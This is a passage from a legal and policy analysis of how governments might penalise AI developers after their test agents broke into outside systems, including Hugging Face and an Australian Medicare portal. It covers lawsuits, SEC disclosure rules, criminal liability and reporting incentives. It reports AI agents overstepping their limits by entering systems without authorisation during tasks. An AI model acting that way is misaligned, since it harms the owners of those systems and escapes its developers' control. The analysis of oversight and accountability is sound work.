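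Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In an email to the Associated Press, he pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. OpenAI also denies stonewalling. The company says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026).

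Pusateri has a point about other companies, since Anthropic's models also broke into strangers' systems. In September, Bonta said his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But similar incidents at a rival are not a defence to a claim about OpenAI's own statements. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

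Other states have moved more cautiously. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, including its models' use of other accounts and services, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. Such a letter takes a state very little effort and makes it much harder for a company to explain later why it deleted logs. Claims under California's Unfair Competition Law can take four years to expire.

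The states will need to get the facts right before they sue. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI was testing that model internally and had not released it, which matters under laws that apply only to products on the market.

Florida has asked for the most drastic remedy. Its attorney general sought a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI's work on frontier models while the case continues, unless a third party oversees that work, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT's effects on users on 1 June, before the Hugging Face breach. That suit asks for up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure,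 according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Most other state actions against OpenAI also concern harm to users rather than hacking, including lawsuits by eight states in October and a subpoena from a coalition of 42 attorneys general in June.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, opened an investigation of the whole industry after the Hugging Face breach. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

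States have won large sums over late notification before. In 2018, Uber paid $148 million to all 50 states and the District of Columbia after hiding a breach for a year. Hackers had taken data on 57 million people, including the licence numbers of about 600,000 American drivers. State data breach laws clearly required Uber to notify those drivers, but they would not have required OpenAI to tell anybody about an agent that entered a server and took no personal data.

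### The four-day rule for listed companies

Companies whose shares trade on an American stock exchange owe a separate duty to investors. A rule the SEC adopted in July 2023 requires a US company to publish a short filing, Form 8-K, within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is *material*. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The filing describes the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company, but can leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The company can delay the filing only if the US Attorney General finds that publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

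The four business days run from the company's decision that the incident is material, which it must make "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. If OpenAI had been a listed company and had judged the Hugging Face breach material on Monday 20 July, when it linked its models to the intrusion, it would have had until Friday 24 July. It announced the breach on 21 July, so it would have met the deadline. If its lawyers had deliberated until 31 July, the deadline would have moved to 6 August, and the SEC would have had to argue that eleven days was an unreasonable delay.

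The rule also puts the duty to disclose on the breached organisation. It defines an incident as an unauthorised event on or through the company's own systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. The takeover of OpenAI's research infrastructure would fit that definition, even though the intruder was OpenAI's own model. If a model broke into a hospital without endangering its developer's systems, the break-in would not count as an incident for the developer, though the developer might still have to disclose it under more general rules, for example if it faced a ruinous lawsuit.

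Among AI developers, the four-day rule covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, whose shares have traded publicly for years. It has also covered SpaceX, which owns the Grok chatbot, since the company listed in June 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing that same month, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). Anthropic is going ahead with a public offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. The rule will apply to each of these two companies once the SEC declares its share registration effective.

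The ban on securities fraud covers private share sales, so Anthropic and OpenAI already cannot legally raise money by lying about their security. A company that goes public must also publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over a material error in it without proving that the company intended to mislead them. SEC staff review the prospectus and can hold up the listing until they are satisfied. A developer that wants to go public soon therefore has a strong reason to search its records for incidents first.

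### The SEC's cases on hidden and understated breaches

| Company | Sum | What was wrong, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2018 | $35 million | Told investors only that breaches were a risk, for almost two years after it had learned of a huge one |
| Intercontinental Exchange, 2024 | $10 million | Took days to tell the SEC about an intrusion that its stock exchanges had to report immediately |
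| Unisys, 2024 | $4 million | Called the risk of a breach hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions, and lacked procedures for passing such news to those who write its filings |
| Avaya, 2024 | $1 million | Admitted that an intruder had read some emails, but not that it had reached at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point, 2024 | $995,000 | Knew of an intrusion but described the risk in generic terms |
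| Mimecast, 2024 | $990,000 | Left out what kind of code the intruder stole and how many encrypted passwords and other credentials it reached |
| SolarWinds, sued in 2023 | Nothing | Allegedly overstated its security before a major hack and understated the hack afterwards |

Yahoo's security team learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. Senior managers and lawyers found out too, but the company did not tell the public until September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. Verizon then cut the price by $350 million, ten times the SEC's penalty, because of this breach and another one.

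The SEC settled with Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast on the same day in October 2024, for a total of just under $7 million. All four had suffered intrusions by the Russia-linked group that hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software. The SEC fined them for giving investors vague or incomplete information, not for missing a deadline. None of the companies admitted or denied the findings.

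The case against Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, is the closest to one about a late report to a government. A special rule requires exchanges to notify the SEC immediately of a system intrusion unless they can conclude at once that it is trivial. The company took four days to decide that an intrusion was trivial, and still had to pay a penalty. No comparable rule applies to AI developers.

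SolarWinds would not settle with the SEC, so the agency's case against the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, went before a judge. In July 2024 the federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had described the attack after discovering it. He found that those claims relied on hindsight and speculation, and he rejected the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity violated a law on accounting controls. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was false, because internal documents seemed to contradict the statement.

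The SEC dropped even that claim in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. But its Republican commissioners, who gained a majority in 2025, had opposed the four-day rule in 2023 and dissented from the settlements of October 2024. Two of them, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, argued that the SEC was second-guessing companies over details that did not matter to investors. A company that lies outright still runs a risk, because a unit the SEC set up in February 2025 lists fraudulent disclosure about cybersecurity among its priorities. No company appears to have paid a penalty for missing the four-day deadline.

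The surviving part of the SolarWinds case looks much like California's case against OpenAI. In both, the government compared a company's public description of its security with what its staff knew. California's case is easier to prove because the state does not have to show that the statements mattered to investors or that OpenAI was at fault in making them.

### What the government must prove

Many AI incidents are too small to be material, particularly at large companies. Suppose an intrusion creates a 5 percent chance of losing $2 billion. Courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its size, which here gives an expected loss of $100 million. That is 10 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $1 billion in revenue, but 0.5 percent for one with $20 billion. Judges don't apply this as a strict formula, and companies must also consider harm to their reputation and the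 chance of lawsuits. California's suit may make future incidents more material, because investors now know that a hack by an agent can lead a state to sue. But an agent that takes over a dormant wiki will rarely matter to the shareholders of a company as large as Alphabet.

Deception is hard to prove when a company speaks in generalities. A court would probably treat "safety is our priority" as an opinion or a boast. But a claim that engineers test every model in an isolated, constantly monitored environment is a statement of fact, which logs can disprove. Companies can respond by promising less, which would leave the public knowing less about how they test. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, even when another rule required disclosure. The SEC can still penalise a missing filing directly,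 but a company with no duty to file can lawfully say nothing.

Even a successful case enforces a duty to customers, under consumer law, or to investors, under securities law, rather than to governments. Neither body of law required OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, and neither would get a confidential technical report to a security agency during an intrusion. A Form 8-K is public, so the intruder can read it as soon as the government can.

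These cases are also slow. The SolarWinds case lasted two years without reaching trial. The suit against Johnson & Johnson began in 2016, and the penalty became final only after the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in 2023. The agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 will be obsolete long before a case of that length ends. California also has a financial reason to settle. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

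### Court orders

Unlike most of the fines described so far, a court order can dictate how a particular company behaves in the future. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a court could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards, and that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public might see much less of that account if the parties settled before trial.

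An order could also impose the reporting duty that SB 53 lacks. The judge could require OpenAI to tell the Attorney General within 48 hours whenever an agent enters a system without permission, even if nobody is hurt. The parties could agree to the same terms in a settlement, which a judge could make binding within months. If the state cannot wait, it can ask for a temporary injunction, as Florida did, but it must then persuade a judge before it has seen most of the evidence.

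OpenAI would have good reason to obey. California law sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of such an order and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. The penalty for a report 30 days late would be no more than $180,000, but the judge could also punish the company for contempt of court. The state would no longer have to argue about whether an incident was catastrophic, material or deceptive, because the order would define what OpenAI had to report.

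The order would bind only OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and other developers might copy its terms to avoid being sued, but they would have no legal duty to. Judges also know less about testing AI models than the engineers they would be supervising, so a detailed order would probably need an independent expert to check compliance, and would need revising as the models changed.

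## Criminal prosecution and referral to the police

No government appears to have prosecuted an AI company because its model broke into someone else's computer, or because the company reported the break-in late. A prosecutor could in principle bring charges for the intrusion itself, for failing to report it, or for concealing it from an authority or lying about it. The intrusion is hard to prove as a crime because hacking laws punish people who mean to hack, and nobody seems to have told the AI agents to hack. Failing to report is a crime in only some countries, and mostly for the breached organisation. Concealment is easier to prove because it is done by people rather than AI agents. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Uber's former head of security of concealing a data breach.

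### Intrusions that nobody intended

Australia's Criminal Code sets a maximum of two years in prison for unauthorised access to restricted data. The offence comes from the Parliament of Australia's *Cybercrime Act 2001* (2001). A prosecutor has to prove that:

- the defendant caused access to, or modification of, data that an access control system protects
- the defendant intended to cause it
- the defendant knew that it was unauthorised

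In the Medicare case, causation would probably not be hard to prove. Under the act, a person causes access by contributing substantially to it, and OpenAI gave the agent its task and ran it without the safeguards on its public models. The small test file that the agent created on the server counts as a modification, because the act's definition includes adding data. The offence also covers conduct abroad. It does require that an access control system protected the files, though not a strong one. OpenAI could argue that there was none, since the agent reached the files through a public page without a password. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information was not behind "a particularly high fence", according to the radio station WBOI.

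Intention and knowledge are much harder to prove. Marles also said that the agent "wasn't asked to" climb the fence, and OpenAI's lawyers would make roughly the same argument to a jury. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), explains that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intention or knowledge. The prosecutor has to prove that the person or company that deployed it had both. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law-firm briefing, adds that much of the evidence would be in another country.

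Section 12.3 of the Criminal Code sets out when a court can attribute a state of mind to a company. A prosecutor can show that the board or a senior manager intended the crime or permitted it. The prosecutor can also show that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the crime, or that the company failed to maintain a culture of obeying the law.

The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, a guide for lawyers, takes the view that the culture rules apply only if some human agent of the company acted with intention, knowledge or recklessness. This could limit their use against a developer that repeatedly ignored signs of misbehaving AI agents, a case for which they otherwise seem well suited. The guide gives the example of a building company that neglects safety, whose crane driver carelessly kills a colleague. The company could be guilty of manslaughter,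 but not of murder unless the driver had the state of mind for murder. On this view, if no person at OpenAI intended the access to the Medicare portal, the company did not intend it either.

Eric Colvin, a law professor whom the guide cites, reads section 12.3 differently, arguing that the fault can lie in the company's culture even if no individual was at fault. On his reading, a prosecutor could charge OpenAI without finding a guilty engineer. The department answers that this would erase the difference between a company that intends a crime and one that is merely negligent. Courts have had few chances to settle the point. The complexity of the rules was one reason the government gave for asking the Australian Law Reform Commission to review them (ALRC 2020).

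Negligence would be much easier to prove. One engineer might leave the safeguards off, another connect the test to the internet, and a third dismiss an alert, without any of them being seriously at fault. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* explains that a court can add up the conduct of any number of employees and find the company negligent as a whole. But the offence of unauthorised access requires intention, so proof of gross negligence alone would not be enough to convict OpenAI.

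The defence may weaken as incidents accumulate. Under the Criminal Code, a person also intends a result if they know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Anthropic found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that ran another million tests without changing anything should expect about 21 more. A prosecutor could argue that such a developer knows its agents will break into somebody's computer. The developer could reply that it did not know which computer they would break into, or that any particular run would end in a break-in. No Australian court appears to have considered this argument about an AI agent.

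Even a conviction would cost the company little. For an offence punishable by two years in prison, Australian law lets a court fine a company up to 600 penalty units, or A$198,000 at the rate in force when the agent entered the portal. An order or a criminal record might matter more, particularly to a company that wants government contracts.

American law has the same gap. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional or knowing access. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* acknowledges this but argues that prosecutors should test the law in court against AI companies. US law makes a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit at work for its benefit. This rule is broader than Australia's, but an AI agent is not an employee. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but only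 in civil cases.

### The Medicare case and the Australian Federal Police

A referral is a request for the police to consider a case, and it does not oblige them to investigate. Services Australia could have made one as the victim, as could a minister or the taskforce that examined the breach. Members of the public can also report a crime. If the Australian Federal Police (AFP) decide to investigate, they send their evidence to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, who decides whether a conviction is reasonably likely and whether a prosecution is in the public interest.

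In September, Prime Minister Albanese promised urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes Marles as saying the breach "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken". Services Australia would not say whether it intended to go to the police.

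Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, asked the AFP about the case at the inquiry in October. In a statement published in early November, the AFP replied that it had received no "formal report of crime" and had not opened an investigation. It also saw no need for further law enforcement action "at this stage", Information Age reports. Asked on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law, Albanese did not answer directly.

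The lack of a report only partly explains why there was no investigation. Police can open a case on their own initiative, and Prime Minister Albanese had described this one on television. More likely, officials doubted that they could prove intent, or thought that a minor breach did not justify the effort. The government has not published the advice that Albanese promised.

Because there has been no investigation, nobody has used police powers to find out what OpenAI's staff knew. Police could still investigate, because federal offences this serious have no time limit for prosecution, but the evidence may not last. Services Australia has closed the portal and moved its data. Most of the other records are in California, and Australian police would need American help to get them.

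Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting" OpenAI and holding its officers accountable. He called the company's cybersecurity "woeful" and said it could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University said that letting the hack go unchallenged would set a poor precedent. She also objected to calling the agent "misaligned", saying that developers build such models to overcome obstacles.

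Walsh's criticism may be fair, but it describes negligence, which is not enough for the access offence. McKay's point is closer to the element a prosecutor would have to prove. If OpenAI's staff knew that an agent given this sort of task would force its way past a barrier, they would find it harder to deny that they expected a break-in.

The case for an investigation is stronger than the case for charges. In an interview about OpenAI's conduct generally, Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, points out that investigators do not wait for all the evidence before they begin; they see something like a car crash and then find out what happened (Marcus, 2026, *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*). In the Medicare case, police could at least have asked whether anybody was watching the agent. If an engineer saw it entering the server and let it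 continue, there would be stronger evidence of intent.

### Laws that make it a crime not to report

Prosecuting a failure to report raises fewer problems with proving intent. The prosecutor must show that the company had a legal duty to report, that the incident qualified, and that no report arrived in time. Some laws also require proof that the company acted knowingly. For AI incidents, the difficulty is usually showing that a duty existed. Australia could not have prosecuted OpenAI for staying silent for a month in August and September, because no law clearly required the company to report.

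Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, makes it a crime to knowingly break its duty to report data breaches. An organisation must tell the privacy commissioner about a breach of personal data under its control as soon as feasible if the breach creates a real risk of significant harm to somebody. The commissioner cannot bring charges or impose a fine, and would have to refer a case to the Attorney General of Canada, who would decide whether to prosecute. No prosecution for an unreported breach appears to have become public since the duty took effect in November 2018.

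Several Asian laws make failing to report a crime for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems:

| Law | Who must report | Maximum punishment for failing to report |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, federal privacy law | Organisations in control of the personal data | C$100,000, if they acted knowingly |
| Singapore, Cybersecurity Act | Owners of critical information infrastructure | S$100,000 and two years in prison |
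| Malaysia, Cyber Security Act | Operators of critical information infrastructure | 500,000 ringgit and ten years in prison |
| Hong Kong, critical infrastructure ordinance | Designated operators | HK$5 million, plus daily fines, for organisations only |

All four laws bind the breached organisation. If an OpenAI agent entered a Singaporean power company's network, the power company's managers could face prison for not reporting it, but OpenAI's managers could not. India's six-hour rule, which also carries a possible prison term, has the wording that could most plausibly cover the developer.

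A legislature could make late reporting an offence regardless of intent. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that liability for missing a reporting deadline need not depend on anyone's state of mind, although he is discussing regulatory penalties and wants criminal law to require fault. A strict rule would suit a company that forgets to file, but prison would be a harsh punishment for an employee who misjudged whether an unusual event counted as a reportable incident. Canada avoids this by requiring knowledge, which is probably also part of the reason nobody uses the offence.

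### Joe Sullivan and Uber

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber's data security in response to a 2014 breach, and Sullivan helped prepare the company's answers. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC under oath about Uber's security.

Ten days later, hackers emailed to say they had found a serious weakness. They had used much the same method as the 2014 intruder and copied the data of 57 million riders and drivers. Sullivan's team paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through Uber's programme for rewarding researchers who reported flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

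Sullivan did not tell the FTC, or the Uber lawyers dealing with it, about the new breach. The following summer Uber agreed a settlement with the FTC, whose staff still believed the case involved only the 2014 breach. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive soon afterwards, Sullivan gave him an account of the new breach that left out the data theft. Khosrowshahi found out what had happened, announced the breach in November 2017 and fired Sullivan.

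Federal prosecutors charged Sullivan in 2020. A jury convicted him in October 2022 of two crimes:

- *Obstruction of an agency proceeding*. The prosecutors had to prove that the FTC had an investigation under way, that Sullivan knew about it, and that he acted corruptly to impede it.
- *Misprision of a felony*, an old offence of hiding somebody else's serious crime. They had to prove that the hackers had committed a felony, that Sullivan knew this and did not report it, and that he took some active step to conceal it. Silence alone would not have been enough.

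Prosecutors asked for Sullivan to serve 15 months in prison. In May 2023 Judge William Orrick instead sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Orrick considered Sullivan's record and how unusual the case was, and warned that people who did the same in future should expect to go to prison.

Sullivan appealed, and the federal appeals court for the western states upheld both convictions in March 2025. He argued, among other things, that the confidentiality agreements had authorised the hackers' access, so he had no felony to hide. The court held that Uber could not authorise an intrusion after it had happened.

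That ruling may matter to AI companies, which often reach agreements with their victims. Slabe notes that Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which he thinks was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Under the appeals court's reasoning, though, an agreement in August could not retroactively authorise an intrusion in July.

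Misprision would be difficult to apply to a break-in by an AI agent. Sullivan hid a crime by two human hackers, who both pleaded guilty. If an agent breaks into a hospital and no person intended it to, there may be no felony for an executive to conceal. Obstruction does not depend on who was to blame for the break-in. The FTC opened an investigation of the AI industry after the Hugging Face breach, so a manager who corruptly hid another intrusion from the agency could face the same obstruction charge as Sullivan. Lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, even if there is no investigation. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic has obstructed an investigation or lied to an agency.

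In Australia, it is an offence to knowingly give a federal agency misleading information, including by omission. If no law required the information, the offence generally applies only if the agency had already warned the sender about it. An unsolicited email to a public mailbox, like the one OpenAI sent to Services Australia, would usually arrive before any warning. A government that wants to rely on this offence should print the warning on its reporting form.

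### South Korea's telephone companies

South Korean authorities referred the country's three main mobile operators to the police in 2025 over evidence of hacks. The most they could fine a company for reporting late was about $20,000, but deceiving officials to obstruct their work is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

| Company | Referral | What the science ministry alleged |
|---|---|---|
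| SK Telecom | July 2025 | After an order to preserve evidence, it altered two servers and handed them over in a state that investigators could not properly analyse |
| KT | October 2025 | It gave false dates for the disposal of servers, and did not disclose for weeks that it had backup logs |
| LG Uplus | December 2025 | It reinstalled or discarded servers after the authorities had told it of a suspected hack |

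The referral of KT shows how investigators can prove concealment from dates alone. KT told investigators that it had taken the servers out of use on 1 August, but they found that it had disposed of the servers in stages, finishing on 13 August, when questions about a hack were already circulating. Investigators later said that KT had also found malicious software on dozens of servers in 2024 and had dealt with it without telling anybody.

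Police searched KT's offices in November 2025 and treated a senior security manager as a suspect. Nobody at any of the three companies appears to have been convicted so far over the handling of evidence. Companies replace servers for ordinary reasons, and a prosecutor must show that someone meant to deceive the investigators. An order to preserve evidence makes intent easier to prove, because a company that has received one can hardly call the disposal routine.

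### The risk to individuals

Uber avoided prosecution. It admitted that its staff had hidden the breach from the FTC and helped prosecutors with their case against Sullivan. It paid $148 million to the states, but its shareholders bore that cost. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive in 2016, knew about the breach and the payment to the hackers, but prosecutors never charged him. Sullivan argued that Uber's lawyers and executives shared responsibility for deciding whom to tell.

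A security chief at an AI company could reasonably conclude that whoever handles a cover-up faces more legal risk than the company or its chief executive. This gives security staff a good reason to refuse to sign a false statement. It also gives them a reason to put their advice in writing and leave the disclosure decision to somebody else, which could slow a report down. In a country where developers have no duty to report, a cautious manager's safest course is often to say nothing to the government, because silence is lawful and an inaccurate statement could be a crime.

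In two cases that Slabe cites, from 1943 and 1975, the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior company officers for what their employees had done. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the officers knew about it. Both cases concerned food and drugs, and an officer could avoid conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. Under a similar rule for incident reports, the executive who decides how many people work on them would risk prosecution if a report was late.

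### Australia's proposed offences

The rapid review of the Medicare breach suggested two new crimes, and the Australian government accepted the recommendation on 10 November 2026. One would cover "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other, a "failure to prevent" offence, would apply to a company that develops a model that behaves harmfully, if the company does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

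The recommendation, which Information Age quotes, is to "consider options" for reforming the criminal law. The Attorney-General's and Home Affairs departments will do this work with the AFP. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* also says the government will consider criminal reform. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* goes further than the recommendation and states that Australia will create the offences.

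Only the offence of egregious non-compliance could apply to a late report. It would depend on the reporting duty that the government plans to legislate, and nobody has yet defined "egregious". The offence would presumably cover hiding a known break-in for a year or ignoring repeated orders from the new regulator, but not missing a 72-hour deadline by a few hours. If it required the company to have known about its duty and disregarded it, a prosecutor could rely on emails between managers and would not need to prove the agent's state of mind. HeadTopics reports that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, but not whether this would include criminal penalties.

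The failure-to-prevent offence has little to do with reporting, since a developer that took poor precautions could be guilty even if it told the government within an hour. The offence is meant to close the gap in the law on intrusion. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

### Comparison with bribery and fraud

"Failure to prevent" offences come from British law. Prosecutors there had struggled to convict large companies because they had to show that somebody very senior was involved. The Bribery Act 2010 made it a crime for a company to fail to prevent bribery by people acting for it, and a similar offence for fraud took effect in September 2025. George (2025) explains in *Personal Responsibility, Corporate Liability and Criminality* that Australia copied the model for the bribery of foreign officials in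 2024.

| Offence | What must have happened | Must it be for someone's benefit? | Who is covered | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, bribery | A person acting for the company paid a bribe | Yes, the company's | Businesses of any size | Adequate procedures |
| UK, fraud | A person acting for the company committed fraud | Yes, the company's or its clients' | Large organisations | Reasonable procedures |
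| Australia, foreign bribery | An associate bribed a foreign official | Yes, the company's | Companies | Adequate procedures |
| Australia, AI (proposed) | A model behaved harmfully | Apparently not | Developers | Reasonable steps, with the burden of proof undecided |

Under the British offences, a prosecutor still has to prove that a person paid a bribe or committed fraud, and the company then has to prove that it had good procedures. An AI agent cannot commit either crime, so simply copying the British fraud offence would not have covered the Medicare breach. The Australian proposal would require harmful conduct by a model instead of a crime by a person.

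Slabe explains in more detail how such an offence could work. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system had caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a company could be convicted over a model it had never released. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed.

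The threshold could exclude many of the incidents that led to the proposal. The agent in the Medicare portal read some files and created another, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. A threshold based on injury or financial loss would exclude that case. If unauthorised access counted as harm, the offence would cover the Medicare case, but also an agent that guessed the password to a forgotten test server.

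### Objections to a failure-to-prevent offence

Critics worry that the threat of prison could discourage AI companies from building data centres in Australia, according to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. The objection is weaker against this offence than against criminal penalties in general, because the British versions fine organisations and do not imprison anybody, and Australia could do the same. Australian workplace manslaughter offences are already much harsher. Slabe, who worked on them as a policy adviser, notes that they expose officers to up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work.

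Reversing the burden of proof is also controversial, since prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime. Slabe replies that the company holds the evidence about its own precautions. This is especially true of AI developers, because outsiders rarely see their logs and test settings. Australia already reverses the burden for foreign bribery. But a small developer with careful engineers who kept poor records might find it harder to prove its case than a large one with a compliance department.

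Developers can fairly ask what precautions are reasonable when models improve every few months. The British and Australian governments dealt with a similar problem in bribery law by publishing guidance, which according to George covers areas such as risk assessment, training, due diligence and monitoring. Guidance for AI could be more specific. For example, it could tell developers to check that a test environment has no internet connection before they run a hacking test in it. Anthropic's three intrusions followed a misunderstanding about whether there was such a connection. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have checked, and judges are used to deciding questions of this kind.

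Other proposals would not give careful companies a defence. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay, suggests treating everything an AI does as if the company had done it. If the law required intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. OpenAI would then be in the same position as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis similarly suggests treating a company's AI much like an employee. Slabe objects that such rules would ignore how careful the company had been, and that a court might need to find a pattern of harmful conduct before inferring a state of mind. Courts would also have to decide whether an AI can have intent, which researchers dispute.

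Slabe does not expect many convictions, and Britain's experience with bribery supports him. The largest cases, including those against Rolls-Royce and Airbus, ended in settlements in which the companies paid hundreds of millions of pounds and avoided conviction. Slabe argues that the offence would still be worthwhile if it changed how companies behave. That seems to have happened with bribery, where the defence gave large companies a reason to set up compliance programmes. An AI developer would have the same reason to keep records of its precautions, which would also help investigators establish when the developer first knew about an intrusion.

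## Whether penalties and legal protection make companies report sooner

A company that hides a security incident is counting on nobody finding out. A government can discourage this by punishing silence more heavily or discovering more incidents. It can also make reporting less risky, for example by promising not to use a company's report against it. Research on polluters, cartels and data breaches suggests that the chance of discovery matters a great deal. There is hardly any such evidence about AI developers, and most of their delays in 2026 did not break a clear legal deadline.

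### When it pays to report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, started from an economic model in which an authority catches only some of those who cause harm, and added the option of owning up. Applied to incident reports, their reasoning means that a company reports when:

*R* < *p* × *S*

- *R* is the cost of reporting. It covers everything the company loses because it reported, including any fine for the incident itself.
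- *p* is the chance that the authority finds out if the company stays silent.
- *S* is the penalty if it does find out. It covers both the incident and the silence.

Suppose a company that keeps quiet has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined €10 million. On average, it will pay €1 million. If the authority charges companies that come forward €990,000, they do slightly better by reporting, and the law deters harmful conduct almost as strongly as before. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authority also doesn't have to track down the companies that report, and that those companies face a known penalty instead of a small chance of a much larger one.

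If a company that stays silent has a 10 percent chance of being fined, its expected loss depends on the maximum fine. California caps the fine at $1 million, so the expected loss is at most $100,000. The EU caps it at 3 percent of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, so that company's expected loss is at most €60 million.

The table shows how likely discovery must be before reporting is cheaper, assuming the authority imposes the maximum fine. Costs are in the same currency as each cap.

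| Cost of reporting | $1 million cap | €600 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 1 million | 100 percent | 0.17 percent |
| 5 million | Silence is always cheaper | 0.83 percent |
| 60 million | Silence is always cheaper | 10 percent |

Nobody knows *p*, the chance of detection, for AI incidents. It was close to 100 percent for the Hugging Face intrusion, because the victim had already announced it and gone to the police. For the Medicare portal it was presumably far lower, since Services Australia had noticed nothing in almost three months.

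Governments can raise *p* without raising fines. An Australian parliamentary committee wants to place evaluators inside AI companies who would report incidents as well as safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Employees could also report incidents, but former staff told a House of Commons committee that contracts and financial disincentives can discourage them from speaking up, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

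### Fines for the incident and fines for silence

A report can also lead to a fine for the poor security it reveals. Call this fine *F*, and the extra fine for not reporting *N*. Ignoring other costs, the company pays *F* if it reports and expects to pay *p* × (*F* + *N*) if it does not. It therefore reports only if:

*N* > *F* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If a company has a 10 percent chance of being caught hiding an incident, the fine for hiding it has to be more than nine times the fine for the incident itself to make reporting less expensive than silence. Courts and regulators usually impose the larger fine for the incident. Australian Clinical Labs paid A$4.2 million for poor security and A$800,000 for its late statement to the regulator. If the penalty for never reporting were also A$800,000, a company in its position would save money by hiding the breach unless the chance of discovery exceeded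 84 percent. A court would probably fine deliberate concealment more heavily, but the fine would have to be about 47 times as large to reach the nine-to-one ratio.

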